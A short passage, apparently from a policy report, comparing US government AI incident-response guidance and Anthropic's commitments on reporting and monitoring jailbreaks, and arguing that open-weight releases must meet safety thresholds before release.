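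The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary and deal mainly with training and evaluation. Anthropic has separately promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for independent testing and watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. These promises cover detection and repair but don't include a level of harm at which Anthropic would suspend the model.

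An open-weight release can't rely on any of these responses, so it would have to meet the whole threshold beforehand.
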